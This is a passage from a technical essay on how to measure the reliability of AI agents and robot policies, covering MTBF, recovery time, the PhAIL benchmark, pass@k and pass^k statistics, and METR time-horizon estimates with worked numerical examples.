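If a company watches the clustered agent for 50 hours after each update, someone will be present for nine in ten of its failures, compared with one in twenty for the steady agent. The clustered agent is the better choice for that company, but a bad one for a customer whose supplier installs updates without warning.

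A buyer with a log of failure times can tell which kind of agent they have from the gaps between failures. Under a constant hazard rate, about 10% of the gaps are shorter than a tenth of the MTBF, compared with about 70% for the clustered agent. Plotting the failures alongside the dates of updates will often show the cause of any clustering.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes a more formal test for agents that measures time in steps. It sorts the steps in an agent's log into states, such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, and counts how often each state leads to another state, to success or to failure. For an unfinished run, it counts the steps taken but no ending. The model uses these counts to estimate the probability of each transition, and assumes that the probabilities depend only on the current state and stay the same throughout a run. The overall hazard can still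 change as the agent moves between states, because the probability of failure can differ from one state to another.

Two checks test these assumptions. The first compares the predicted and actual distributions of the number of steps to success, and the second tests whether also knowing the previous state improves the predictions. On 15 sets of simulated logs in which the previous state did matter, the first check rejected none and the second rejected all 15. A model can therefore match the distribution of steps to success well and still be wrong about how the agent works. The tests used only simulated or controlled logs, so they don't establish how often real agents meet the assumptions.

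### Hours or tasks

Suppose agent A does ten tasks an hour and fails 1% of them, while agent B does two an hour and fails 2%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| MTBF in hours | 10 | 25 |
| MTBF in tasks | 100 | 50 |
| Failures in 1,000 tasks | 10 | 20 |
| Hours needed for 1,000 tasks | 100 | 500 |

B goes two and a half times as long between failures, but only because it works more slowly. A company with 1,000 invoices to process would get twice as many failures from B and wait five times as long for the work to be finished.

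Tasks are usually the right unit when the amount of work is fixed. Hours are better when the harm or the cost of supervision grows with time, as with a robot that works near people or an agent that monitors a plant's sensors and has no separate tasks to count. Even then, B's longer MTBF is not a good reason to prefer it. If A's failures depend on how many tasks it does rather than how long it runs, slowing it to two tasks an hour would raise its MTBF to 50 hours, twice B's.

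Counting idle time also inflates an MTBF measured in hours. An agent that is on call 24 hours a day but works for six of them has an MTBF four times as long in calendar hours as in working hours. A developer who reports MTBF in hours should therefore say which of the two they used, and how many tasks the agent did in that time.

A similar problem arises with the computer clusters that train AI models. *revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, a commentary on a study of such clusters, notes how much results can differ when weighted by number of jobs rather than by node-minutes (one machine working for one minute). Suppose a cluster runs 1,000 small jobs of one machine-hour each, of which 10 fail, and 10 large jobs of 1,000 machine-hours each, of which 5 fail. About 1.5% of the jobs fail, but the failed jobs account for 46% of the machine-hours.

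### Recovery time and availability

An agent that fails often may still be useful if it recovers quickly. Mean time to recovery (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the system works properly again. Availability is the share of time in which the system is working:

availability = MTBF/(MTBF + MTTR),

where MTBF counts only working time.

Availability depends only on the ratio of uptime to downtime, so it can hide frequent short failures. A system that works for 99 hours and then stops for one hour has an availability of 99%, and so does one that works for 99 minutes and then stops for one minute. With a constant hazard rate, a three-hour job that can't survive an interruption would succeed 97% of the time on the first system and 16% on the second. A user who sends short requests and can repeat them may be better off with the second, since it stops for only a minute at a time.

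The Robot Report describes research covering more than 400 factories, in which the average robot cell (a robot with its conveyors, sensors and other equipment) worked 88% of the time and had a mean time to failure of 87 minutes. These figures imply stops of about 12 minutes, roughly five times in an eight-hour shift. A cell that ran for 87 hours and then broke down for 12 would also have an availability of 88%, but the factory would need a very different maintenance team. It also matters whether the figures cover the whole cell or only the robot, because 80% of the stops came from problems unrelated to the robot itself.

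*MTTR-A* (Barak Or, 2025) proposes a measure of recovery time for groups of language-model agents that work together. Such a group can keep running after its reasoning has gone off course, and a conventional uptime monitor would not detect this. The measure is the time the group takes to detect the problem, choose a response and carry it out. The paper also defines a "normalised recovery ratio", 1 − MTTR/MTBF, and proves that it never exceeds the availability.

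To test the measure, he ran 200 simulated cycles in which a program searched a collection of news articles. It registered a fault mainly when the best article matched the query poorly, then picked one of four responses. Median recovery took 4.5 seconds when the program retried a tool, 5.9 when it made a new plan, 7.0 when it returned to an earlier state, and 12.2 when it asked for human approval. The delays were simulated, as Or acknowledges, and few human supervisors approve anything in 12 seconds, so these times are weak evidence about real agents.

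The paper also misreads its main result. The overall median recovery time was 6.21 seconds and the MTBF was 6.73 seconds, which gives a ratio of 1 − 6.21/6.73, or 0.077. The paper takes this to mean that the system spent about 8% of its time recovering, but the ratio is a lower bound on the share of time the system spent working. The availability formula gives that share as 6.73/(6.73 + 6.21), or 52%, so the system spent nearly half its time recovering. If the 6.73 seconds includes recovery time, as one line of the paper's algorithm suggests, the system was working only 8% of the time.

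A more basic problem is deciding when recovery time starts. Under the formal definition, it starts when the system detects a fault, although the breakdown into stages includes detection time. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes industrial systems whose monitoring data stay normal for long periods while their output gets worse. Suppose an agent works well for 720 hours, then misfiles invoices for 72 hours before anyone notices, and an engineer fixes it in ten minutes. Recovery took ten minutes and availability was 99.98% if we count from detection, but recovery took three days and availability was 91% if we count from the first misfiled invoice.

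Recovery time is worth measuring for agents, but it should start at the first wrong output, which someone may have to find afterwards by checking old work, and include the time needed to repair that work.

### PhAIL and the time-to-success curve

Few AI benchmarks report an MTBF. PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard), which Positronic Robotics launched in March 2026, is an exception. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that it would measure robots by units per hour and MTBF instead of the usual success rate. The company's Sergey Arkhangelskiy (2026) argued in *PhAIL*, a paper from that May, that none of these figures is enough on its own.

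The benchmark compares four policies, which are trained models that turn camera images into robot arm movements. They are OpenPI π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, GR00T N1.6 from NVIDIA, ACT, and SmolVLA from Hugging Face. In each episode, the arm moves spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another, with a limit of 30 seconds per item. A typical episode has eight items, so it lasts up to four minutes. A computer chose the policy at random, and the operator didn't know which one was running.

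The analysis covers about 995 episodes. In 396 of them a person operated the same arm by remote control, and the four policies ran the other 599. All four policies learned from the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours in total. Their training settings were mostly defaults, so better tuning could change their ranking.

Arkhangelskiy starts from a curve, F(t), which gives the share of placements a policy completes within t seconds. The curve rises steeply at first if the robot is fast, and it levels off below 100% if some placements never succeed. He treats an item dropped outside the workspace as a placement that would take infinitely long. He treats a placement still in progress when time ran out as censored, since the robot might have finished it.

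Suppose a robot makes five attempts. It succeeds after 10, 20 and 40 seconds, loses one item for good, and is still working on another when the operator stops it at 30 seconds. At 10 seconds, one of five attempts succeeds, leaving 80% unfinished. At 20 seconds, one of the remaining four succeeds, leaving 80% × 3/4 = 60%. The stopped attempt then drops out of the count. At 40 seconds, one of the remaining two succeeds, leaving 30%. The estimated success rate levels off at 70%, between the 60% you get by counting the stopped attempt as a failure and the 75% you get by deleting it. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times. It assumes that the stopped attempt was as likely to succeed as the others still unfinished, which is wrong if the robot was stuck and could not have recovered.

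The usual summaries can all be computed from the curve, given a time limit τ per placement.

| Summary | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Success rate | F(τ), the height of the curve at the limit |
| Median time to success | the time at which the curve reaches 50% |
| Mean time per attempt, capped at τ | the area between the curve and 100%, up to τ |
| Throughput | falls as the mean time per attempt rises |
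| MTBF | mean time per attempt divided by 1 − F(τ) |

The last formula is again exposure divided by failures, because the mean time is the exposure per attempt and 1 − F(τ) is the number of failures per attempt.

### How the timeout changes the figures

Suppose a robot places 60% of items in exactly 20 seconds and can't place the other 40%. If each attempt has a 60-second limit, the average attempt takes 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 seconds. The MTBF is 36/0.4 = 90 seconds, and the robot places 60 items an hour. With a 120-second limit, the average attempt takes 60 seconds, the MTBF rises to 150 seconds, and throughput falls to 36 items an hour. The MTBF rises only because the robot spends longer on each item it can't place before the attempt counts as a failure.

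Arkhangelskiy found the same trade-off in his data when he varied the limit from 30 to 240 seconds. A benchmark rewards a long limit if it publishes only MTBF and a short one if it publishes only throughput.

The company's launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*, gives actual MTBF values, in which it counts both failures and "assists" by the operator.

| | Units per hour | Items completed | MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|
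| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | not given |
| Person, driving the arm | 330 | 100% | not given |
| OpenPI | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 minutes |
| GR00T | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 minutes |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 minutes |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 minutes |

OpenPI completes about four and a half times as large a share of its items as SmolVLA, but its MTBF is only one and a half times as long. The four-minute limit is probably the reason. In the later paper, 64% to 89% of episodes run out of time, depending on the policy, and this is the most common way for an episode to fall short of success. If each timeout counts as an assist, a policy's MTBF will be close to four minutes almost regardless of how well it works.

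OpenPI had about seven safety stops, in which the operator halts a dangerous movement, in 165 episodes. If every episode had lasted four minutes, that would be one stop per 94 minutes. The post's figure for the best model, which "needs operator intervention every four minutes", therefore mostly reflects unfinished work.

### Four summaries, three leaders

| | Success within 30 seconds | Mean time per item | Speed relative to human | Chance of beating human |
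|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | **51%** | **77.2 s** | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| OpenPI | 47% | 77.7 s | **13.8%** | 10.0% |
| ACT | 44% | 100.9 s | 10.5% | **13.4%** |
| SmolVLA | not given | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 2.7% |

The mean times use a cap of 240 seconds, and the person driving the arm averaged 10.5 seconds. Speed relative to the human is the person's mean time divided by the policy's, calculated for each object and then averaged across objects. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen placement by the policy is faster than a randomly chosen one by the person. GR00T leads on two of these summaries, and OpenPI and ACT lead on one each.

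The swaps between GR00T and OpenPI don't mean much, because their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely on both mean time and relative speed, and neither of Arkhangelskiy's tests detected a difference between them. ACT's change of position is more informative. Its curve crosses theirs, starting higher at short times and ending lower at long ones, because ACT completes more placements very quickly but gets stuck more often on the rest. The person is about seven times faster than any policy, so only a policy's quickest placements can beat the person's time.

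When two curves cross, each policy is better for some jobs. If a conveyor allows ten seconds per item, the height of the curve at ten seconds matters most. If the robot has all night to empty the bins, the later part of the curve matters more. When one curve is above the other at every time, its policy is at least as good under any time limit.

### How many episodes each test needed

Arkhangelskiy tested whether two policies differed at all by measuring the largest vertical gap between their curves for each object and averaging the four gaps. This is a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. He then repeatedly drew small samples from his data to find how many episodes each test needed to detect a difference in at least 80% of samples. The table gives the number of episodes needed per policy and object.

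| Pair | Largest-gap test | Success within 30 or 60 seconds | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T and ACT | 25 | more than 30 | more than 30 |
| OpenPI and ACT | 30 | more than 30 | more than 30 |
| OpenPI and GR00T | more than 30 | more than 30 | more than 30 |
| OpenPI and SmolVLA | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GR00T and SmolVLA | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| ACT and SmolVLA | 10 | 5 | 5 |

For OpenPI and GR00T, he estimates that the largest-gap test would need about 45. The test did better on two of the close pairs because it can detect a gap anywhere on the curve, while a success rate covers only one time. For the large gaps, the simpler tests were as good or better. The largest-gap test doesn't show which policy is better, so he uses a summary such as relative speed for that. Since the samples came from the same data as the observed gaps, 25 and 30 will be too low if luck made those gaps wider than the true ones.

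The paper also claims that its test needs about 30 times fewer episodes than a comparison of success rates, and the company repeats the claim in *How do you know if you're making progress?*. This overstates the advantage, because the 600 to 1,500 paired episodes given for comparing success rates are for detecting a 5-point difference, whereas the close pairs had average largest gaps of 12 to 18 points. Larger differences need far fewer trials. The paper's formula also gives only about 310 to 780 pairs for the 5-point difference, roughly half the stated numbers. For a 15-point difference, with the policies disagreeing on a quarter of paired episodes, it gives about 85. The largest-gap test needs 25 to 45 episodes, which is two to three times fewer and still a useful saving when each episode takes minutes of a real robot's time.

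### Moving a camera and a bin

Between episodes, the operators varied the positions of the external camera and the outbound bin. The camera had a clear view when the two were on the same side of the workspace, but the other bin partly blocked its view when they were on opposite sides.

| Items completed | Same side | Opposite sides | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 57.8% | 35.6% | 22.2 |
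| OpenPI | 51.1% | 45.0% | 6.1 |
| ACT | 35.6% | 31.6% | 4.0 |
| SmolVLA | 12.1% | 9.5% | 2.6 |

GR00T beats OpenPI by nearly 7 points with the clear view and loses by more than 9 with the blocked one. They nearly tie overall because the average combines two quite different results. A warehouse that can mount its camera where the view stays clear should probably test GR00T first, even though OpenPI has the higher MTBF in the launch post.

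Completion also varied by object. *Introducing PhAIL* reports averages of 50% for spoons, 38% for towels, 27% for batteries and 26% for scissors. The company points out that spoons also had the most training data, at 340 minutes compared with 134 to 178 for the others. But with only four objects, the data can't separate the effect of training from how hard each object is to pick up.

ACT seems to do best on safety stops, which occurred in 2.0% of its episodes, against 4.2% for both OpenPI and GR00T. But ACT had only about three stops in 151 episodes and OpenPI about seven in 165. If the two were equally safe, a result at least this favourable to ACT would occur by chance about one time in five. An appendix to the paper also gives conflicting rates of 0% for ACT, 4.5% for OpenPI and 2.9% for GR00T. ACT lost the most items outside the workspace, in 5.7% of placements, against 4.2% for OpenPI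 and 3.5% for GR00T. A buyer worried about people near the arm would look mainly at safety stops, while one whose robot handles glass bottles would look at lost items.

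## What do repeated runs of the same task reveal?

An overall success rate doesn't show whether an agent keeps failing at the same tasks or fails occasionally at all of them. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on a set of ten tasks. The first always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the other two, while the second solves each task 80% of the time. One run per task would give both a score of about 80%, so a tester has to run the same tasks again to tell them apart.

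Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. Both are averaged over tasks.

| | Single run | pass^2 | pass^8 | pass@2 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable agent | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic agent | 80% | 64% | 17% | 96% | nearly 100% |

The erratic agent is better where someone can easily check results and repeat a failed run without harm. A programmer with a good set of tests can run it until the tests pass, which takes 1.25 attempts on average. Retrying never helps the predictable agent. Even without a way to check results, taking the majority answer from three runs would raise the erratic agent's success rate to about 90% and leave the predictable agent's at 80%.

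The predictable agent is better for routine work that nobody checks, provided the user knows which tasks it can do. Once a company has given the two tasks the agent can't do to a person, the agent completes the other eight every time. The erratic agent would still fail in a fifth of its runs, whichever tasks the company reassigned.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code, where tests can often pick out a correct program. It traces pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in which agents handle customer-service requests. On τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs but solved only about 25% of tasks eight times out of eight. That is poor reliability, but if every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, it would have solved only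 about 2% of them (0.61⁸) all eight times. Many of its failures must therefore have been concentrated in particular tasks.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If an agent makes n runs of a task and c of them succeed, the standard estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k), and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The second subtracts the share in which every run failed.

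Suppose four of five runs succeed and k is 2. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.60. Squaring the success rate gives 0.8² = 0.64, which is too high because it also counts each run paired with itself. Of the 25 ordered pairs it counts, 16 are double successes, including four self-pairs. Removing all five self-pairs leaves 12 double successes out of 20, or 0.60. On average, squaring overstates pass^2 by p(1 − p)/n, where p is the task's true success rate and n is the number of runs. No pair of different runs contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1.

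These estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, but a single estimate from five runs is still rough. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that the formula for pass^k assumes independent runs with the same chance of success. If a server fault spoils all five runs at once, they contain little more information than one run. k also can't be larger than n, the number of runs. When the two are equal, the estimate of pass^k for each task is either 1 or 0, so seven successes in eight runs count the same as none.

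A much larger error comes from averaging success rates across tasks before calculating pass^k. For the predictable agent, raising the overall success rate to the eighth power gives 17%, but its pass^8 is 80%. The tester has to estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Averaging first makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

The runs also need to use the same settings. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests 12 models in five scaffolds, runs each task three times at each level of reasoning effort (low, medium and high) and calculates pass@3 and pass^3 separately for each level. Pooling all nine runs would mix the agent's inconsistency with the effect of the effort setting.

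### How k changes a comparison

As with success over many steps, a larger k can make a modest gap look wide. If one agent succeeds in 95% of runs on every task and another in 90%, their pass^8 figures are 66% and 43%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 23. On pass@8, both agents score almost 100%. If each agent instead failed every run on a fixed set of tasks and passed every run on the rest, the gap would stay at 5 points for every k.

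Pass^k can also reverse the single-run ranking of two agents. An agent that succeeds in 85% of runs on every task scores 85% on single runs, compared with 80% for the predictable agent, but its pass^8 is only 27%, while the predictable agent's is still 80%. A developer who chooses k after seeing the results can therefore sometimes choose which agent wins. Publishing the share of tasks with each number of successes from 0 to n would let readers calculate pass^k for any k up to n.

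### What makes computer-use agents inconsistent?

In one test, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5, in a scaffold called Agent S3, ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so it was inconsistent on about 42%.

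Most of the experiments used three runs per task, on what the results imply were about 360 tasks.

| | Single run | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard | Two more successes after a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% | 70% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two. All three agents are much closer to the predictable agent than to the erratic one, though none is fully predictable. When Claude succeeded in one run of a task, it succeeded in both other runs 87% of the time.

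The researchers used two tests to compare two settings, such as the original instructions and clearer ones. They matched each task with itself across the settings, which removes most of the effect of the large differences in difficulty between tasks.

McNemar's test uses only the tasks that changed between "solved every time" and "not solved every time". Its statistic is (gained − lost)²/(gained + lost), where "gained" and "lost" are the numbers of tasks that became or stopped being fully reliable. A value above about 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 30 tasks gain full reliability and 10 lose it, the statistic is 400/40 = 10, which is strong evidence of improvement. If 110 gain it and 90 lose it, the net gain is still 20 tasks, but the statistic is only 400/200 = 2, which is not significant.

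McNemar's test misses a task that improves from one success in three runs to two. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can detect such changes. It takes the difference in the number of successes for each task, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the improvements outweigh the declines.

The randomness with which a language model picks its next word is an obvious possible cause of inconsistency, but not the only one. The researchers removed it for three smaller models by making them always take the most probable option and by stopping other requests on the server from affecting the calculation. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still solved more tasks in a single run than in three runs out of three, so their results still varied between runs.

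With the randomness removed, the results for Qwen and UI-TARS-1.5 were close to the example at the start of this section. Qwen succeeded in 29.3% of single runs and UI-TARS-1.5 in 29.0%, so a normal leaderboard would show a tie, but UI-TARS-1.5 scored about 4 points higher on pass^3.

Small changes in the environment accounted for some of the inconsistency. After cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude lost a net 20 tasks that it had solved every time. GPT-5 lost 10 and Kimi lost 1, but neither loss was statistically significant.

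Unclear instructions mattered more. The researchers rewrote each task to state what the scoring program would check. Separately, they kept the original instructions and allowed up to five retries. After each failure, a simulated user either said only that the run had failed or explained what was wrong.

| pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
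| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

When its instructions were clarified, Kimi gained a net 9 fully reliable tasks, meaning tasks it completed in all three runs. This gain was not statistically significant under McNemar's test, but the rise in successes per task was significant under the Wilcoxon test. The researchers needed both tests to see that Kimi was succeeding in more runs without often reaching three out of three.

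The gains from retries call for more caution because each of those "runs" could contain six attempts, and the simulated user could tell from the scoring program when an attempt had failed. This is closer to an agent working with an expert supervisor than to one working alone. The clarified instructions also drew on the scoring program, so part of their benefit may have come from telling agents about scoring criteria that a real user wouldn't care about.

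An unclear or easily missed requirement can cause the same failure repeatedly. In *ShellBench*, 331 of 531 attempts failed only because of how they named their sources. These attempts appear to be at a single task, since the benchmark gives each task 531 attempts. When 62% of attempts by many different agents fail for one reason, rerunning them is unlikely to help much.

In the last experiments of the computer-use study, agents received a plan based on their earlier runs of the same task. After two rounds, pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, although only GPT-5's gain was significant. Claude dropped from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round and recovered to 66.2% after the second. The program that wrote the plans had data on which earlier runs had succeeded. A company whose agents repeat the same jobs could collect that data, but a user with a new task could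 not.

### Agreement between runs in METR's data

METR, a research non-profit, has published one of the largest sets of repeated runs. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks, mostly in software, which each model typically attempts eight times. METR uses these attempts to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate reaches a level such as 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human needs to complete it.

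Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for 83% of pairs of model and task, all of the model's runs had the same result. The figure would have been only about 60% if every run had been independent, with the success rate that a standard curve predicts from the task's length.

The 60% may seem high, but it is less surprising than the other 23 points because many of the tasks are very easy or very hard for a given model. Eight independent runs that each have a 99% chance of success all agree 92% of the time, while eight runs that each have a 50% chance all agree less than 1% of the time.

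There are two likely explanations. First, tasks that take a human equally long may differ greatly in difficulty for a model. If a model always solves half the one-hour tasks and never solves the rest, the curve correctly gives 50% for one-hour tasks overall, but repeated runs of any one task all give the same result. Second, the runs may depend on one another, for example because METR launched them together and they shared a fault. Agreement between runs can't distinguish these explanations, and Nguyen and Fithian's preferred statistical model allows for both. It also gives less weight to extra runs of the same task, since they mostly repeat what earlier runs showed.

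Zhao looked for shared faults by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. A new batch began whenever more than an hour passed between start times. Pairs from the same batch were not detectably more likely to succeed together. In METR's newer data, the estimated extra correlation was −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.09. This is only weak evidence for the explanation based on differences between tasks, because in Zhao's simulations the test detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

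Requiring repeated success also shortens the time horizon. Zhao reports an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who fitted pass^4 curves to two releases of METR's data. These curves give the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. On average across models, that length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in the older release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. At these ratios, a two-hour horizon would become about 50 minutes.

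The actual ratios lie between two extremes. If a model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, requiring four successes would not shorten its horizon. If it had a constant chance of failing per minute of human work on each task, four runs of a task would carry the same risk as one run of a task four times as long, so the horizon would be a quarter as long. This assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Shared faults would also lower the ratio, because they make four successes in a row more common than independent runs would.

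### If users run each task only once

The main objection to pass^k is that few people run the same task k times. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight wants one booking, so the single-run success rate is the figure that matters to them. Pass^8 also doesn't give the chance of completing eight different jobs without a failure. If a company picks eight jobs at random from a large pool, and the predictable agent can do 80% of that pool, its chance of completing all eight is 17%, the same as the erratic agent's.

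The objection is correct for one-off jobs. But repeated runs also show whether a user can foresee the failures, which matters even to someone who will run each job once. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of single runs, and a company tries every task three times and gives each agent only the tasks it completed every time. The predictable agent keeps 80% of the tasks and never fails again. The erratic agent keeps about half of them by luck and still fails in 20% of runs, so the trial did not reduce its failure rate.

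Real agents fall between these cases, and the computer-use results suggest that such a trial is well worth running for all three of the strongest models. But the trial helps only if later jobs resemble the tested ones. Users tend to repeat tasks with small differences, such as a new date or a reworded request, and an agent may solve one version and fail another. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a benchmark of 544 elementary questions that measures whether models can solve simple tasks, and slight variations of them, every time. Such a test is closer to ordinary use than eight identical runs.

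For an unfamiliar job, a user can run the agent several times and see whether the answers agree. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* found that agreement between an agent's final diagnoses across runs was the best available sign that a diagnosis was correct, better than the probabilities the model gave to its own words. When the researchers withheld information about the patient, accuracy and agreement both fell, but the model's probabilities did not reliably fall. A hospital could use agreement between runs to decide which cases go to a doctor first.

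Agreement between runs is a poor way to detect a mistake that an agent makes every time. If the predictable agent gives the same wrong answer in every run of its two impossible tasks, it will look as trustworthy on those as on the other eight. The agent's own confidence may not reveal the mistake either. According to Princeton's summary of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, agents have become better at matching their average confidence to their average accuracy, but not at telling which tasks they will solve. Someone still has to check whether a sample of the unanimous answers is correct.

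Even a buyer who cares only about single-run performance should ask for results from more than one run per task. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models as tools for automating medical assessment and ran each one three times. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely in at least one run. Anyone who tested those models only once, and happened to get a successful run, would have ranked them among the best.

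## How should reliability be stated when tasks differ in length?

A success rate depends on the length of the tasks tested. Suppose an agent completes 95% of five-minute tasks and 40% of day-long ones. Its overall success rate could fall anywhere between those figures, depending on how many tasks of each length the tester chose. A time horizon, the task length at which an agent's predicted success rate falls to a level such as 50% or 80%, depends less on that choice.

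### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses measured human times for 148 tasks and researchers' estimates for another 21. The tasks range from about one second to about 30 hours. Each measured length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

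Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts anything below it as a failure. It then fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an ordinary logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length, so statisticians call it log-logistic. METR gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, so that the group doesn't dominate the fit. For the confidence interval, Kwa and colleagues redrew the task groups, tasks and runs at random 10,000 times.

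With a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.8, the curve gives these values:

| Task length | 15 min | 42 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 90% | 80% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The 80% horizon is therefore 42 minutes.

The hours are human working time, not the time the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. The people had little background knowledge of the projects. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, and that agents' success was in line with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

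A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest values and the gap between levels

In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 3 hours at 80%. The first figure is a lower bound because METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

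The estimates were already rough below that limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that more of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses. The best models also complete nearly every task in the suite, which makes them hard to tell apart.

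METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help measure the strongest models at 50% reliability, but they won't help much in measuring reliability at 99%, which requires a great many short tasks.

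The 80% horizon has long been much shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 at both levels.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 3 h | at least 5 |

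A manager who hears "16 hours" and gives the agent two-day projects should expect it to fail about half of them. It would fail one in five even on three-hour tasks.

### Extrapolating to 99%

Many users need better than 80% reliability, but a 99% horizon depends heavily on which curve they use to calculate it.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested the simplest one. It assumes a constant hazard rate, but in human working time instead of clock time. An agent's success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by h, the 50% horizon, so h is its half-life. The success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), and the horizon at success rate p is

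h × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

For 99%, ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) is 0.0145, or about 1/69.

On METR's log-logistic curve, the horizon at success rate p is

h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β).

With a slope of 0.8, the multiplier for 99% is (1/99)^1.25, or about 1/312.

The table applies both formulas to a 12-hour horizon. The last column uses a slope of 0.61, the value for Claude Opus 4.6 in Zhao's study of repeated runs.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | Log-logistic, slope 0.61 |
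|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.1 hours | 73 min |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 46 min | 19 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 2.3 min | 22 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 min | 8 seconds | half a second |

All three columns start from the same measured horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of nearly 30. None of these curves is a safe basis for deciding whether an agent can do a ten-minute job unsupervised.

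Zhao's fits to the two public releases of METR's data show how unstable such extrapolations are. Zhao reports each model's 50% horizon and slope, and the other two columns are calculated from these using the formula.

| Model and data release | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, older release | 121 min | 35 min | 1.9 min |
| GPT-5, newer release | 241 min | 42 min | 44 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Pro, newer release | 218 min | 55 min | 2.3 min |
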